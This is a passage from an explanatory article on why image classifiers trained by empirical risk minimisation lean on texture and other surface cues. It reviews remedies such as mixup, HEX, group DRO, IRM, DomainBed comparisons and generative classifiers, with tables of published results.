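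3. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test image than that.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million pictures and lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. ImageNet-trained models with similar accuracy on photographs would score about 14%, so CLIP kept about 31 of its 36 points of advantage over them. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Near-copies of the test images were evidently not the main reason for CLIP's success.

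The same experiments show that extra data can help mainly on pictures of the same kind. Adding ImageNet's training pictures to the web collection in step 1 raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet's own test set and 5.5 on ImageNet-V2, but by only 1.6 on sketches and 0.3 on renditions, and it lowered accuracy on ObjectNet by 0.8. The model may have learned ImageNet's surface regularities, or just its labelling conventions.

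The pruning in step 3 removed sketches that closely resembled the test images but left millions of other drawings in the training set. A model could still learn from these what drawings are like in general. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest of the collection. At least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million pictures, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. After the earlier pruning, at least 6.4% of the web pictures were still renditions.

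They then trained CLIP models on four sets of 57 million pictures each. The table gives average accuracy on several test sets of each kind, from which the researchers had removed pictures of the wrong style.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
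| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP models trained without renditions kept less than half of CLIP's accuracy on them. A comparison with ResNets trained on ImageNet showed that these models had also lost most of CLIP's effective robustness to renditions. They kept all of its robustness to natural photographs from other datasets, such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

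The filtering removed every picture that the classifiers labelled with low confidence, so the natural set also lacks collages, partly stylised photographs and other ambiguous cases. But adding clear renditions is enough to restore the lost accuracy, as the last two rows of the table show. The effect was about the same size for training sets of 4 million pictures as for 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold at larger scales, but checking this directly would require more pictures of a single style.

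The result is especially relevant to surface statistics because they counted a picture as natural if it preserved fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. The natural training set therefore contained almost no pictures that lacked fine texture. Minimising the training error on such a set does little to make a model rely on outlines instead of texture, and the resulting model did badly when texture was missing.

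An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Networks must therefore learn something from photographs that also applies to drawings. The comparison with people also overstates people's advantage, since most have seen many drawings before they are tested on sketches.

### Which losses have closed

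Judging by test scores alone, training on web-scale data had removed most of the accuracy loss on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet by 2021 and about half of the loss on ImageNet-V2, but a sizeable loss remained on ImageNet-Sketch. Model size also mattered, as a smaller CLIP model from OpenAI scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 69.2% on ImageNet-R but only 44.1% on ObjectNet.

The improvement on photographs is the better evidence of broader generalisation, because it remained when whole styles were removed from the training data. The models improved on renditions mainly because the training distribution now included drawings. That is enough for a user who wants a model to recognise cartoons, but it does not show that the model would recognise objects in a style absent from its training data, which is what Jo and Bengio doubted.

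*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was not robust to artificial distortions or adversarial attacks, and that overlap between training and test data may explain part of CLIP's robustness to natural changes.

CLIP models also rely on spurious cues of their own. In 2024 Qizhou Wang and colleagues sorted photographs of animals by background and looked for backgrounds on which a CLIP model did much worse, such as grass instead of snow behind a polar bear. Other CLIP models also did poorly on the same pictures, while models trained on ImageNet were much less affected. The difference is partly due to the researchers having chosen backgrounds that were hard for CLIP. But earlier test sets had the opposite bias, since their makers often designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Larger models and better training data reduced the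 problem.

In the 2025 study of frequency shortcuts, ImageNet-trained networks still did worse on renditions of the classes they recognised by texture. Test scores for the leading multimodal models of 2026 are hard to interpret because their developers generally do not publish the training images, so outside researchers cannot remove the drawings and retrain the model. A high score on ImageNet-R could mean that such a model generalises from photographs to drawings, or only that it has trained on many drawings.

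## Changing the data, the objective or the network

If minimising the average training error makes networks rely on surface statistics, a different objective should reduce that reliance even when the training images stay the same. If the training images cause the reliance, training with ERM on different images should reduce it. Researchers have tried both changes, and some have changed the network instead.

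### Blending pairs of images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, present their method as a step beyond ERM. They train a network on blends of two random training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blend the labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and each label is a list of class probabilities. A blend of 70% of a ship picture and 30% of a horse picture gets the label "70% ship, 30% horse".

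ERM minimises the loss only on the training examples, so a large network can memorise them and behave erratically between them. Mixup encourages the network's output to change linearly between examples. It lowered the test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. With 80% of the training labels randomised, it lowered the test error at the end of training from 73.9% to 30.9%.

Whether mixup goes beyond ERM depends partly on how ERM is defined. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that the mixup loss equals an ordinary empirical risk on transformed and randomly perturbed examples. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible model that minimises the mixup loss also minimises the original empirical risk. For simpler models, the two minimisers can differ. In an example from *Unification and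 Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), the input is −1 or +1, and the label is positive a quarter of the time for −1 and three quarters of the time for +1. Ordinary logistic regression fits these frequencies exactly with a weight of $\ln 3$. At the blended input 0.5 it predicts a probability of 0.634, but the average blended label there is 0.625, so training with mixup gives a slightly smaller weight, though both models still predict the same classes.

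Mixup has no obvious way to weaken a surface cue, because it blends the cue and the label in the same proportion. For a linear model with squared error, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the cues and $c$ is the vector of their covariances with the label. Blending pairs of independent examples multiplies both $\Sigma$ and $c$ by the average of $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$, and this factor cancels in $\Sigma^{-1}c$. In the example of ships and horses, such a model would give shape a weight of 0.32 and texture 0.67, with or without mixup.

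Zhang and colleagues tested mixup on adversarial examples. It reduced a ResNet-101's error from 90.7% to 75.2% under a single-step attack, but only from 99.9% to 99.6% under a ten-step attack. They did not test it on images with altered textures or frequencies.

### Mixing the strengths of waves

Other changes to the data break the link between a particular cue and the label. In 2021, Qinwei Xu and colleagues proposed mixing the Fourier amplitudes of two images while keeping the phases of the first. If $A(x)$ and $P(x)$ are the amplitudes and phases of image $x$, and $x_2$ is another training image, the new image is

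$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\Big(\big[(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda A(x_2)\big]\,e^{iP(x)}\Big)$$

and it keeps the label of $x$. The row of pixels 9, 4, 3, 4 from the background section has an average of 5, a slow wave of strength 3 and a fast wave of strength 1. Suppose that the second image has the same average but strengths of 1 and 3. Mixing them equally gives both waves a strength of 2, and the row becomes 9, 3, 5, 3. The first pixel is still the brightest, because every wave kept its position, but fine variation now makes up more of the row.

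If $\lambda$ were always 1 and the second image were random, amplitudes would no longer predict the label. ERM would then give them no weight, as with texture in the balanced pictures of ships and horses, even though the objective stays the same. Training on stylised images and Jo and Bengio's training on all filtered versions work the same way, each with a different cue.

Mixing amplitudes cannot remove a cue that depends on the phases, such as a grass background. Amplitudes may not be the most important cue. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every test image the same average amplitudes, networks did only slightly worse than people.

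### When unbalanced data help

Making a shortcut uninformative can backfire, as Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers to classify lists of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 by whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right label in training, then tested the networks on lists in which it was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 training runs that reached 100% accuracy on those lists.

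| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | In 70% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang explain the second row by shortcut saturation. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the network learns it quickly and its loss on the majority of lists falls almost to zero. The exceptions then supply most of the gradient and push the network towards the true rule. At the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as that from the other lists. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks went through similar stages. Large gradients from the exceptions are not sufficient, though, because the one-layer networks never escaped the shortcut even with a ratio of about 9. The researchers suggest that a second layer lets the network develop the true rule alongside the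 shortcut.

The result is a weaker argument against balanced data than it first appears. At 50% the shortcut carries no information, so the networks that failed there probably failed to learn the true rule, which is hard because knowing four of the five numbers does not help predict whether the sum is odd. Imbalance may have helped the networks learn a difficult rule rather than helping them stop using a shortcut. On an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, every two-layer, two-head run succeeded with balanced data. With a stronger penalty on large weights, success was also often temporary, as 21 of the 30 runs at 90% reached full accuracy but 15 of those later lost it. The researchers used no images and did not run the usual balancing methods.

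### Subtracting texture from the network's scores

*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) responded directly to Jo and Bengio. Its method, HEX, measures texture separately and removes the influence of texture during training.

The texture measure is based on the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side. In the row 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, a 0 follows a 0 three times, and each of the other three combinations occurs twice. The counts describe fine texture but not where anything is in the image. The researchers built a trainable version and used digits from four datasets to check what it captures. A simple classifier given its output identified the dataset 74% of the time (chance is 25%) but the digit only 16% of the time (chance is 10%).

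HEX then works as follows:

1. An ordinary network and the texture block each compute features for a batch of images. The last layer turns both sets of features into class scores, $F_A$, with one row per image and one column per class.
2. The same layer computes scores from the texture features alone, $F_G$, with the other features set to zero.
3. A projection subtracts from $F_A$ everything that a linear combination of the columns of $F_G$ can predict:

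$$F_L=\big(I-F_G(F_G^{\top}F_G)^{-1}F_G^{\top}\big)F_A$$

4. Gradient descent minimises the loss of the remaining scores, $F_L$.
5. For new images, the network uses its own features and sets the texture features to zero.

For example, suppose texture alone gives four images the scores 1, 1, −1, −1 for "ship", and all features together give 3, 1, −1, −3. The best prediction of the second list from the first is 2, 2, −2, −2. Subtracting this prediction from the second list leaves 1, −1, 1, −1, which is uncorrelated with the texture scores.

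The projection works only if texture and shape disagree in some images. If they agreed in every image, as in the earlier case of two perfect cues, scores based on shape would be proportional to scores based on texture, and the projection would leave nothing to train on.

To test HEX on the 2017 filters, the researchers made three versions of the MNIST digits: unfiltered, radially filtered and randomly filtered. They trained on two versions and tested on the third. In the harder condition, the digits 0–4 had one version in training and 5–9 the other, so the filter partly revealed the label. In this condition, HEX did best when the test digits were randomly filtered, but over the whole condition a network with the texture block and no projection did about as well. When the filters were unrelated to the digits, a variant with an ordinary small network in place of the texture block did best.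 The experiment therefore doesn't show that subtracting texture caused the improvement. Jo and Bengio had also left MNIST out of their work because filtering made its digits so hard to recognise.

Researchers evaluated HEX on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. HEX raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2%. The gain was 6.6 points on cartoons but only 2.3 on sketches, which have the least texture.

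A related method appeared in the 2019 paper that introduced ImageNet-Sketch. It penalises a network if small patches of an image reveal the class. Let $z_{ij}$ be the features at position $(i,j)$ of an early layer, and let a small classifier $h$ try to predict the label from each position separately. The network minimises

$$\hat R(f)-\lambda\,\underset{i,j}{\operatorname{average}}\;\hat R\big(h(z_{ij})\big)$$

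while $h$ minimises its own error. The early layers therefore have to make the patches uninformative while still allowing the whole network to recognise the object. On ImageNet-Sketch, this improved AlexNet's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Like HEX, the penalty requires the researcher to decide in advance which information is superficial, and a patch may contain an eye or a wheel as well as texture.

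### Minimising the error of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, replaces the average over all examples with the error of the worst group:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\hat R_g(f)$$

Here $\hat R_g(f)$ is the average loss on the training examples of group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases the weights of groups with high losses.

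The pictures in the example of ships and horses can be split into a group in which texture matches the label and a group in which it misleads. The texture rule has an error of 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, while the shape rule has an error of 10% in both. ERM selects the texture rule because its average error is 5%, compared with 10% for the shape rule. Group DRO selects the shape rule because its error in its worst group is 10%, compared with 100% for the texture rule. The training pictures are the same, so here the objective does change which rule is selected.

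Group DRO needs group labels, so someone must identify the misleading cue beforehand. A very flexible network can also memorise its training set, which leaves almost no training error in any group and so nearly minimises both the average and the worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore needed strong regularisation, such as a large weight penalty or early stopping, for group DRO to help.

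### Looking for cues that work everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs less information. The training images must come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and the algorithm must know which image came from which, but nobody has to name the surface cue. IRM looks for features $\Phi$ and a last layer $w$ that solve

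$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e \hat R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\ \text{minimises}\ \hat R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{over}\ w'\ \text{for every}\ e$$

where $\hat R_e$ is the empirical risk in environment $e$. One last layer has to be the best possible in every environment at once.

Suppose that shape indicates the correct class in 90% of pictures in each of two environments, while texture does so in 90% of pictures in the first and 80% in the second. The best weight for shape is $\ln 9=2.20$ in both environments, but the best weight for texture is 2.20 in the first and $\ln 4=1.39$ in the second. If the features simply include texture, no single last layer is best in both environments, so the constraint rules out such features.

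The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the total risk. It fixes the last layer at the number 1 and penalises the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that number:

$$\sum_e\Big[\hat R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}\hat R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed in 2020 how IRM can fail. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while $d$ other features have averages that vary between environments. If the features and classifier are linear, IRM needs more than $d$ environments. With $d$ or fewer environments in general position, some combination of the varying features looks invariant and can give a lower training risk than the truly invariant features.

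For example, suppose texture and background are two noisy surface cues, with average strengths of 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in another. Their sum has an average strength of 4 in both, so it appears to be an invariant feature. A third environment with strengths of 3 and 3 would show that it isn't, because the sum would then be 6. Even a tiny greyscale photograph has hundreds of wave amplitudes that might vary, while standard collections have only a few environments.

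For nonlinear features, the same researchers proved that a model can nearly satisfy the practical penalty and still, on images far from the training environments, behave like one trained by ERM. Adding environments then helps only if they nearly cover the images the model will later process.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods on equal terms. Both had helped to develop IRM, and Lopez-Paz had also co-invented mixup. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets, each divided into domains such as drawing styles or camera sites. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy for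 some of the methods, with settings chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

| Method | PACS | Camera traps | DomainNet | All seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% |
| Mixup between domains | 84.3% | 48.9% | 39.6% | 67.1% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 84.1% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% |

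CORAL makes the averages and covariances of a network's features similar across domains. No method beat ERM's overall average by more than 0.2 points. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four datasets where the researchers compared them. They attribute this to a larger pretrained network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. AlexNet with HEX had scored 70.2% on PACS, so these ordinary improvements had a much larger effect than HEX did.

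The task here differs from the one on which group DRO works well. Group DRO treated each domain as a group, but a surface cue may help in every training domain. If it does, giving more weight to one domain does not discourage the network from using the cue.

The results for Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, suggest why a better objective may go unnoticed. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in some domains, but the relationship reverses in another. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, as is usual, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they chose settings by accuracy on images from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could evidently produce models that relied less on colour, but selection on the training domains missed them because colour helps there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the second comparison valid,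 because nobody would have images from the hidden domain in practice. Even when settings were chosen this way, IRM averaged about 69% on the other six datasets and ERM about 71%.

According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the later edition of DomainBed, with 14 algorithms, showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Newer papers do report improvements over ERM. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM averages 83.8% on PACS, IRM 81.1% and SAGM 86.4%. SAGM beats that ERM baseline by 2.6 points, but it beats the 85.7% that ERM reached in 2020 by only 0.7 points, less than the stated uncertainty of SAGM's score.

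Other claims depend on how the researchers ran the comparison. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports beating ERM on all five of DomainBed's real datasets, but with settings chosen on the hidden domain. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of more than two points on PACS, but with the pretrained layers frozen, a setup in which ERM scored only 62.2%. When the researchers trained all the layers and used photographs as the hidden domain, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

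Averages over hidden domains can also conceal large differences, so *DGSAM* (2025) reports the spread across domains too. In the 2026 results for PACS, ERM classified 95.9% of photographs correctly but only 76.0% of cartoons. DomainBed shows that ERM is hard to beat, but not that it generalises well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained on realistic photographs to recognise cartoons, and note that collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

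### Learning to model the image

Generative classifiers change the objective without using group or domain labels. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, how probable an image is for each class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images of a given class. To classify a picture, they added random noise, had the model estimate that noise once for each class, and chose the class with the smallest average error.

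An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a few cues predict the label. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, so in a photo of a bird against water it keeps learning about the bird after it has learned about the water. All models were trained from scratch, and their settings were chosen without information about the distribution shift. The difficult test in the table measures accuracy on the worst group, on a new source, or on both.

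| Dataset | Usual test, ERM | Usual test, generative | Difficult test, ERM | Difficult test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tumours, new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

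On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models fell on the same line relating accuracy on usual data to accuracy on difficult data as the ordinary models, so their gains came with better accuracy in general. On CelebA and CivilComments they were above the line, which is called effective robustness. The size of the Waterbirds gain also depends on the models not being pretrained. A network pretrained on ImageNet with a refitted last layer had reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst group.

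The best evidence that the objective matters is a comparison of networks with the same design on CivilComments. A network trained to predict only the label scored 35.7% on the worst group. Training it to model the text as well, but without conditioning on the label, gave 35.4%. Modelling the text given the label raised the score to 61.4%, though accuracy on the usual test fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. The gradient from the majority examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one, which fits the theory of gradient starvation.

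The comparison is less well controlled for images, because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, but none was as large as the diffusion model. Earlier reports that generative classifiers are biased towards shape are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that extra pretraining data or the noise used in diffusion may be responsible, and Wolff and colleagues traced Imagen's high shape bias to the way it shrinks images.

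A generative classifier still uses a surface cue when that cue is truly the better predictor. In the ships and horses example, a perfect generative classifier would multiply the odds from the two cues and so would follow texture too. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, generative and discriminative training have the same target, the probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, so they can differ only in what they learn from limited data.

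Li and colleagues found this dependence on the data in a simulation with a core feature, a spurious feature that predicted the class correctly 90% of the time, and many noise features. When the core feature varied little within each class, a simple generative model almost ignored the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the core feature varied four times as much, logistic regression did better on both the usual test and the difficult one. Diffusion classifiers are also too slow for most uses because they process each image many times for every class.

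### Widening the pooling window

A network's design can also favour one cue over another. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) tried to increase the use of shape without retraining the filters. Max pooling keeps only the largest output in each window. They set the window's dilation to 2, so that it skips every other position and a three-by-three window spans five by five. They froze the filters of a pretrained ResNeXt-50 and trained only a new last layer on each dataset. For comparison, they used a network that had been trained on ImageNet with dilated filters.

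| Dataset | Standard network | Dilated pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

By Sawada and colleagues' own measure, four of the datasets are dominated by shape. Accuracy with dilated pooling rose on two of these and fell on the other two, although the researchers claim consistent improvements on such datasets in their abstract. The loss on dog breeds might mean that the network uses less texture, or just that the later layers receive inputs they were not trained on. A cue-conflict test could help to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not run one.

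The dilated filters are better evidence that a design can change which cues a network uses. Networks with these filters did better on all four shape datasets but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds, where the texture of the coat is useful. These results suggest that the best design depends on the task.

### What depends on the objective

Several remedies, such as training on stylised images, change what a network relies on while keeping ERM. Adversarial training also changes what the network relies on, but it departs from ERM by minimising the loss on each image after the small change that raises that loss most. Other remedies mostly make the test images more familiar. For example, CLIP's training set includes millions of drawings. Mixup is not designed to do either, and its gains on ordinary test images are not evidence that a network uses different cues.

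Group DRO and IRM show that the objective can matter, but both need group or environment labels, which ERM does not receive. Much of their benefit seems to come from this extra information, since Kirichenko and colleagues roughly matched group DRO by refitting only the last layer on group-balanced images. Results with a generative objective, which needs no such labels, are therefore the clearest evidence that training networks to predict only the class label can lead them to neglect a reliable core feature.
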